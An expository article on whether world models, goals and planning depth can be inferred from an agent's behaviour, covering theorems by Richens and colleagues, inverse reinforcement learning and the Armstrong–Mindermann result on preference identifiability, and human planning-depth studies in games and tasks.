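Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Model-free training may still produce a general agent, but that agent will have learned a world model. They also state that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

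Three facts support calling the encoded information a world model anyway. The recovery procedure is the same for every agent and needs no training examples, so the observer can't be supplying the knowledge. A trained probe, by contrast, may itself compute the information it seems to find in a network. The recovered model also describes the real environment, whereas older theorems in decision theory show only that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had certain beliefs and desires, and those beliefs may be false. Finally, because a network computes its choices from its internal activity, that activity must contain the information.

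The main argument against the name is that an observer may be able to compute a model that the agent itself can't use. Suppose someone can say, for any number, whether its square is greater than 2. We can find the square root of 2 to any precision by asking them about 1.4, 1.5, 1.41 and so on, even if they have never calculated a square root. An observer might work out 0.7 from the agent's choices in the same way.

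The proof strengthens this objection because it requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals like those in the example. An agent could meet this requirement by storing its first action for each value of k, together with a routine for returning to S and taking R. An observer could recover the 0.7 from this short list, but the list would be useless to the agent for any other goal. Richens and colleagues point out that competence at such simple tasks implies enough knowledge to succeed, in principle, at any task. But succeeding would still require extracting that knowledge and planning with it, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent can do either.

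A revaluation test that changes where R leads could help distinguish an agent that uses a model from one with a list of stored choices. Without such evidence, "world model" is a reasonable name for the information in a general agent's policy, but misleading if it suggests that the agent simulates the future. Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations of the world, and the theorem doesn't refute him, because the information it guarantees may not be explicit.

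The procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly and fails at the goals the procedure relies on, although a probe might still find the model. If the observer instead assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, but this assumption presupposes that the agent has a model.

### Adapting to changed conditions

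An earlier theorem concerns agents that keep one goal while their environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent must know to make good decisions after any of a large set of changes, if it is told what has changed but cannot practise. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects.

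They proved that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, an agent that decides optimally after every such change must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its success. A causal model gives the probabilities of events and predicts what would happen if someone intervened. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may leave out weak causes.

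The proof also uses the point where a decision switches. Suppose a drug is worth giving when a patient's chance of having a disease is above 50%, and the chance on one ward is 80%. An observer tells the agent that a random fraction q of the patients have been cured. The chance of disease is then 0.8 × (1 − q), so a good agent stops giving the drug when q reaches 0.375. The observer can recover the original chance from this point, since 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Similar tests can distinguish causes from symptoms, because removing a cause changes the chance of disease and suppressing a symptom doesn't.

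Coping with such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. If two features of a state always change together, an agent can plan for any goal by predicting both, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might alter one separately. The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to agents whose actions change the world, but they haven't proved this.

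### Good predictions without the expected model

Both theorems require competence across many goals or conditions. A system can excel at a single task without learning the model that researchers expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

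The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions instead matched a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When the researchers fitted a simple model to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

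A small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so one could object that the network couldn't have inferred the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct force values from each test system in the training data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again failed to recover Newton's law. But predicting orbits doesn't require a concept of force. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and the network may have learned something closer to Kepler's geometric rules.

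Networks trained on the board game Othello seem instead to have learned only as much about the board as their original task required. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves and then to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many of them allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. This result is consistent with the 2025 theorem, because predicting the next move is not evidence that a network can achieve a wide range of goals.

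Even agents with a built-in world model can succeed when that model is inaccurate. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to predict how their own internal representation of the environment will change. In a task that involved swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an agent given images and the true velocities scored 865, nearly as high as the 878 scored by an agent given the full physical state. But the first agent's predictions 30 steps ahead accounted for only 5% of the variation in its internal representation, compared with 83% for the second.

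Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that such agents may have learned shortcuts for the task, or that the networks that choose actions and estimate values may contain predictive information the world model lacks. They tested three kinds of agent on three simple tasks and present the results as counterexamples, not a general rule. The results show that an agent's success doesn't establish that the component its designers call a world model is accurate.

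## Can goals and planning depth be recovered from choices?

An observer who knows how an agent's world works may still not know what the agent wants. Someone who takes R in the original L/R problem may want the 6 at B, or may just like R. Solving an MDP produces a policy from rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, using observed behaviour to infer rewards that would explain it. Inverse planning is a closely related method in which the observer asks which goals, beliefs or planning limits would make the observed actions likely.

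### From actions to goals

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods in 2000. It looks for the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). If every reward in the L/R problem must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is widest when R and "up" get 1 and L and "down" get −1. Those rewards fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, but they only restate its policy and look nothing like the real payments of 1, 6, 3 and 0.

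Most later methods assume that agents choose well on the whole but make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value the agent places on action a, and the sum covers all available actions a′. The sensitivity β sets how strongly these values affect choices. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the action it values most.

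Bayes' rule then turns choices into probabilities for each possible goal g:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The first term on the right is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. The product multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions, assuming g is the goal. Suppose an agent at S wants to reach either A or B, reaching its goal is worth 4, and β is 0.5. An agent heading for B takes R with probability 0.88, and one heading for A takes R with probability 0.12. If both goals were equally likely at first, seeing R once raises the probability of B to 88%, and seeing it twice raises it to 98%. Orseau and colleagues reasoned in much the same way about which balloon their triangle was trying to reach.

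### Many rewards, one policy

The inference in that example relied heavily on the list of possible goals. Without it, many rewards fit the same optimal behaviour. "R, then up" is optimal for payments of 3, 1, 6 and 0, but also for any others where "up" pays more than "down" and the total for R and "up" exceeds the payment for L. Rewards that are all zero fit too, because they make every policy optimal.

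Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if all courses of action take the same number of steps. With the softmax rule, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer can't tell from choices alone whether an agent cares a lot or just chooses consistently.

An experimenter can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by changing the environment. If an optimal agent switches from R to L once L pays more than 7, then R and what follows it must together be worth 7 to the agent. If the experimenter makes R lead to A instead, and the agent now switches once L pays more than 1, then R itself is worth 1 and B is worth 6. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, that observing optimal behaviour under all possible transition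 rules determines the rewards, apart from harmless differences such as scale.

### Short-sighted, or fond of R?

That result holds only if the agent plans perfectly. If the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans, either planning limits or rewards can explain the same choices. With β = 0.5 and the original payments, an agent that looks two steps ahead values R at 7 and L at 3, so it takes R with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. An agent that looks only one step ahead values R at 1 and L at 3, so it takes R with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

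Suppose the agent takes R three times in four attempts. The probability of this record is proportional to 0.88³ × 0.12, or about 0.081, at depth 2, and to 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014, at depth 1. The record is therefore about 5.7 times as likely at depth 2 as at depth 1. But an agent that looks one step ahead and enjoys taking R as much as 6 extra points would value R at 7 and also take it with probability 0.88. More choices in the same problem would not distinguish this agent from the one that looks two steps ahead.

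People also plan in ways that a single number for depth can't capture. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes experiments in which participants had to accept large losses to reach larger gains. Participants tended to prune, meaning they stopped considering unpromising courses of action. The table shows how often four agents with β = 0.5 would take R in three versions of the L/R problem. L always yields 3. The pruning agent looks two steps ahead but ignores whatever follows a large loss.

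| Agent | R pays 1, "up" pays 6 | R pays 1, "up" pays 0 | R costs 10, "up" pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks two steps ahead | 88% | 27% | 97% |
| Looks one step ahead | 27% | 27% | under 1% |
| Looks one step ahead and likes R | 88% | 88% | 3% |
| Looks two steps ahead but prunes | 88% | 27% | under 1% |

Three of the agents make the same choices in the first version. The second version, a revaluation test, singles out the agent that likes R. Only the third version separates the pruning agent from the full two-step planner, and anyone who saw only that version would probably call the pruning agent short-sighted.

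### Any goal fits any behaviour

The table works because it contains only four agents. A fifth might look one step ahead and like R only when there is a 6 at B, and it would match the two-step planner in the first two versions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this difficulty is completely general. They define a planner as any function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. Explaining a policy means finding a planner and a reward function with:

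p(R) = π

The planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. It can be any such function, so for every reward function and every policy, some planner would produce that policy in pursuit of that reward, however badly. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every policy.

They single out three explanations that fit any policy but are useless. In the first, the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The L/R agent, for example, would take R because it wants to take R, and "up" because it wants to take "up". The third reverses both this reward and this planner, so the agent always takes the action it hates most.

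More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. The L/R table would become part of a larger policy, which the same three explanations would also fit.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation, including the true one, contains enough information to generate the policy, since a short instruction can apply the planner to the reward. Another short instruction can turn the policy into any of the three useless explanations. If K stands for complexity, then:

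K(useless explanation) ≤ K(true explanation) + c

Here c is the length of the extra instructions, which is small in any reasonable programming language, so the useless explanations are never much more complex than the true one. The same goes for the true explanation with both signs reversed, where the agent wants the opposite of what it really wants and its planner reliably gets the wrong result.

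The useless explanations don't need a table of everything the agent does, which might be much longer than a planner and a goal. They can instead contain the shortest program for the policy, and that program may itself contain a planner and a goal, like the "device" programs that Orseau and colleagues considered.

The inequality doesn't prove that a simplicity prior would favour the useless explanations. Such priors usually halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the useless explanations were even 20 bits longer than the true one, each would be about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that, for people, the true explanation is far more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify how far each person departs from their own interests in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers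 affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree across cultures about which choices are mistakes, and change their own minds over time. An explanation that separates people's wants from their errors has to settle these questions, which a description of their policy can leave open.

This part of the case is a conjecture, as they acknowledge, but it is plausible for people. It is less convincing for an artificial agent that engineers built from a reward function and a search program, because those two parts may well be the shortest description of its behaviour. The true explanation could then be about as simple as the useless ones, and the observer would still need some other reason to choose it.

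### What extra assumptions can do

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Researchers can build such assumptions into their methods, for example by starting with a planner that follows the softmax rule and changing it only as far as the behaviour requires.

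In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting as if he has that pair. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and the stronger hand takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call, so the call alone doesn't show which one she has. Another option is to look inside the agent.

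If we could read Alice's program, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that estimate is high or when it is low. But we would need to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents that. Nothing in a brain or a trained network has a label, so researchers have to use probes and interventions to establish what the parts represent. We might also learn Alice's goal by watching a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she wants the same thing in both hands and plays sensibly in at least one.

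A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because the observer may become confident of a false conclusion. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead and therefore takes R 27% of the time in the original problem. An observer knows the rewards for L and R but wrongly assumes that the agent looks two steps ahead. With β = 0.5, the 27% rate would then imply that the agent values R at 1 in total, 2 less than L. Since R gives a reward of 1 before B is counted, the observer concludes that the 6 at B is worth nothing to the agent. More data would make the observer more confident of this. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might give up the 6, even though the agent would have been glad to have it pointed out.

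Mistakes in human planning are often systematic in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Owain Evans and colleagues, who found that methods that treat errors as random noise give wrong results when people repeat the same kind of mistake. Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with people's preferences.

### Measuring depth when the goal is known

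In games, researchers can usually safely assume that players want to win, so they can fix the goal and infer how the players plan. Chess has a long history in this research, but Kuperwajs and colleagues note that no theory yet describes human chess planning step by step. Many laboratory tasks, by contrast, are too short for anyone to plan far ahead.

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 × 9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue, too many to search exhaustively, but its rules are simple enough for a computer to model each decision.

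*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes the model, which scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as two pieces in a row with room to extend. It then searches best-first, repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides. Suppose moves X and Y initially score 3 and 2. The model first evaluates the opponent's replies to X. If the best reply lowers X to 0, the model evaluates the replies to Y next, because Y now has the higher score. It also prunes moves with low scores. To reproduce human errors, it adds random noise to the scores and ignores some features at random on each move, as if the player had overlooked them.

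Van Opheusden and colleagues fit the model to each person's moves by looking for the settings that make those moves most likely. They calculated depth from the fitted search rather than observing it directly. They found robust evidence that depth increases with expertise, and experts also overlooked fewer features. When players were given different time limits per move, the estimated depth changed with the limit.

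*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, treats the last finding as an important contribution to the long debate about whether experts search more deeply or recognise patterns better. The evidence from chess is mixed. Some studies found no difference in search between experts and novices, while others found that time pressure or counting backwards harmed experts' play more than novices', as one would expect if experts relied more on search. The four-in-a-row results suggest that both abilities improve together, but the division between them depends on the model. A player who recognises that a pattern wins in three moves doesn't need to search those moves. A model that lacks the pattern may fit the player's success with deeper search instead.

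Independent measurements can partly guard against this. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* applies the same model to people with damage to an area at the front of the brain, and measures their playing strength separately, from their wins, losses and draws against five levels of computer opponent. This separate measure can show whether the fitted settings are related to success, but it can't confirm that a setting called "depth" measures planning depth.

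Planning depth also isn't a fixed trait, since people seem to plan as far ahead as a problem demands. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in problems that required planning one to eight steps ahead. The researchers compared people's initial plans, before they first turned back, with those of eight simulated planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, the planner that most often fitted best was the one with the minimum depth the problems required. But anyone who finds the solution to a five-step problem will appear to have planned at least five steps ahead, regardless of how they found it.

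### Inferring how long an agent computes

The softmax rule has a weakness for measuring planning because it makes mistakes depend only on how much each action is worth, and ignores how hard that is to find out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze. The agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when finding the route to the orange one requires a longer search. The orange star's value and distance haven't changed, so no softmax rule based on them can explain the switch, but an agent that stops searching too early would behave this way.

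Jacob and colleagues therefore infer a computation budget, which is the number of steps an agent's search runs before it acts. The budget can vary from one decision to the next, so the model averages over its possible values n:

P(a | s) = Σₙ P(n) × P(a | s, n)

If an agent in the L/R problem looks two steps ahead 60% of the time and one step ahead otherwise, it takes R with probability 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.64. Many search methods can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. A single run up to the largest budget therefore also produces the answers for all the smaller ones, which is faster than running each budget separately.

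The method was tested on three tasks. In the first, five simulated agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moved through mazes with five exits of different value. In the second, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. The data came from 46,994 rounds in 948 games between people, and the budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the listener would interpret a word. The third task was to predict moves in human chess games. The standard alternative was the softmax rule in the first two tasks and a search of fixed length with an adjustable exploration constant in chess. The figures below show how often each model made the right prediction.

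| Task | No search | Fixed search | Standard alternative | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | 5% | 16% | 20% | 44% |
| Colour the speaker meant | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Next move in chess | 42.06% | 43.64% | 43.77% | 44.17% |

In the mazes, the method recovered all five search depths almost perfectly, but the conditions were ideal because the simulated agents followed exactly the kind of search that the method assumes. Even then, it predicted fewer than half of the agents' moves. Jacob and colleagues attribute the errors entirely to the rewards it inferred for the exits, so the method could model the planning correctly and still get the goals wrong.

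In the colour task, the model with inferred budgets was hardly more accurate than one that did no reasoning about the listener. When the researchers grouped the games by difficulty instead of by the players' skill, it did slightly worse, at 82.7%. The inferred budgets were sensible, in that the weakest players appeared to use words only literally and stronger ones sometimes considered the listener's view. But because the accuracies were so close, the colour predictions give little reason to prefer this account of the players over others.

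For chess, the researchers trained a network on about 6 million human moves to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They then fitted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) budgets to about 75,000 moves from players with known ratings and time limits. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. All three trends make sense, and none was built into the model.

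The standard alternative fitted nearly as well, though. In this model, every player does the same amount of search, but players can differ in how much they trust their first impressions. Under this model, stronger players and those with more time rely less on their impressions and more on what the search finds. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy is weak evidence that strong players search longer rather than just make better use of the same search.

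### Making the planning visible

Choices leave much about planning undetermined because people can plan in far more ways than they can act. In one route-planning task, a person can make only eight different sequences of choices, but could consider the possible future states in more than 2.7 billion different orders. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, collecting a reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10 points at each stop. To observe part of their planning, experimenters hid the rewards and let participants click on stops to reveal them before setting off. Each click made them wait three seconds. The clicks therefore showed which rewards participants examined, in what order, and when they quit looking.

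In the first experiment, 95 people made 81.5% of their clicks on a route that then looked best, compared with 51.7% for a simulated player who clicked at random. A model that weighed each click's likely benefit against its cost fitted 45 participants best, versions of best-first search fitted 41, and other models fitted the remaining nine.

People also changed their method to suit the problem. In a second experiment with 298 participants, the largest gains and losses could be near the start of each route, near the end, or anywhere. People tended to check the first stop on several routes when the large amounts were near the start, and to follow one route to its end when the large amounts were there. In a third experiment, participants could click on the stops in any order. When the last stops mattered most, they usually looked at those first and worked backwards. A model that always searches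 forward to a fixed depth would misdescribe how they planned, even if it predicted their final choices well.

The clicks are much better evidence about process than the choices alone, but they have limits. The screen kept every revealed reward in view, whereas people planning in their heads have to remember what they have found. Having to click may also have made participants more methodical. The experiments show how people gather information when it has a visible cost, and mental planning may follow similar rules without being the same process.

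### Does a fitted depth describe a process?

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe tree search as the dominant framework for modelling human planning. They note that planning can't be observed, and that researchers mostly infer it by checking how well a model predicts choices. Several findings suggest that these models capture something about real planning. The planning depth fitted to people's choices changes with practice and time limits, as real planning depth should. A study of 12.5 million online chess games found that players, especially strong ones, spent longer on positions where more computation would improve their choice. Researchers estimated this benefit with the chess engine Stockfish, so the evidence doesn't depend on a model fitted to the players' moves.

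However, the fitted numbers can be hard to believe if taken literally. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* gives an average of 636 search steps per move for experienced four-in-a-row players, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the brain appears to simulate future states at two speeds, 40 to 200 milliseconds per step and about 800 milliseconds per step. At those speeds, 636 steps in a row would take between 25 seconds and eight and a half minutes. The comparison is rough, because the brain might evaluate several positions at once and a step in the model may not match a step in the brain. But it suggests that people reach similar moves with much less search than the model uses, perhaps because they recognise more patterns or group several moves into one.

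Researchers trained a neural network to predict people's moves in four-in-a-row and looked for positions where it predicted better than the existing planning model. They then added a preference for certain openings to the model and adjusted how it handles the end of the game. The original parameters had presumably absorbed some of these habits, so the fitted planning depth can change when someone improves another part of the model. The two-step task has a similar problem. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that choices that seem model-free may come from people who plan but misunderstand the task, just as apparent planning may come from a learned rule.

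A fitted planning depth most reliably shows which consequences affect an agent's choices. If the goal is known and an experimenter varies payoffs at different distances, a depth of three can mean that the agent responds to payoffs up to three steps away and ignores those beyond. This helps predict where the agent will make mistakes, whether or not it works out those consequences when it chooses.

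An inferred planning horizon can't show that a network plans, because the network can copy its horizon from a planner, as the Atari network did. Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players of any given rating, would make a good test. If it imitates them well, Jacob and colleagues' method should assign it a larger search budget at a rating of 2500 than at 700, even though it makes one pass through the same eight layers for each move at either rating.
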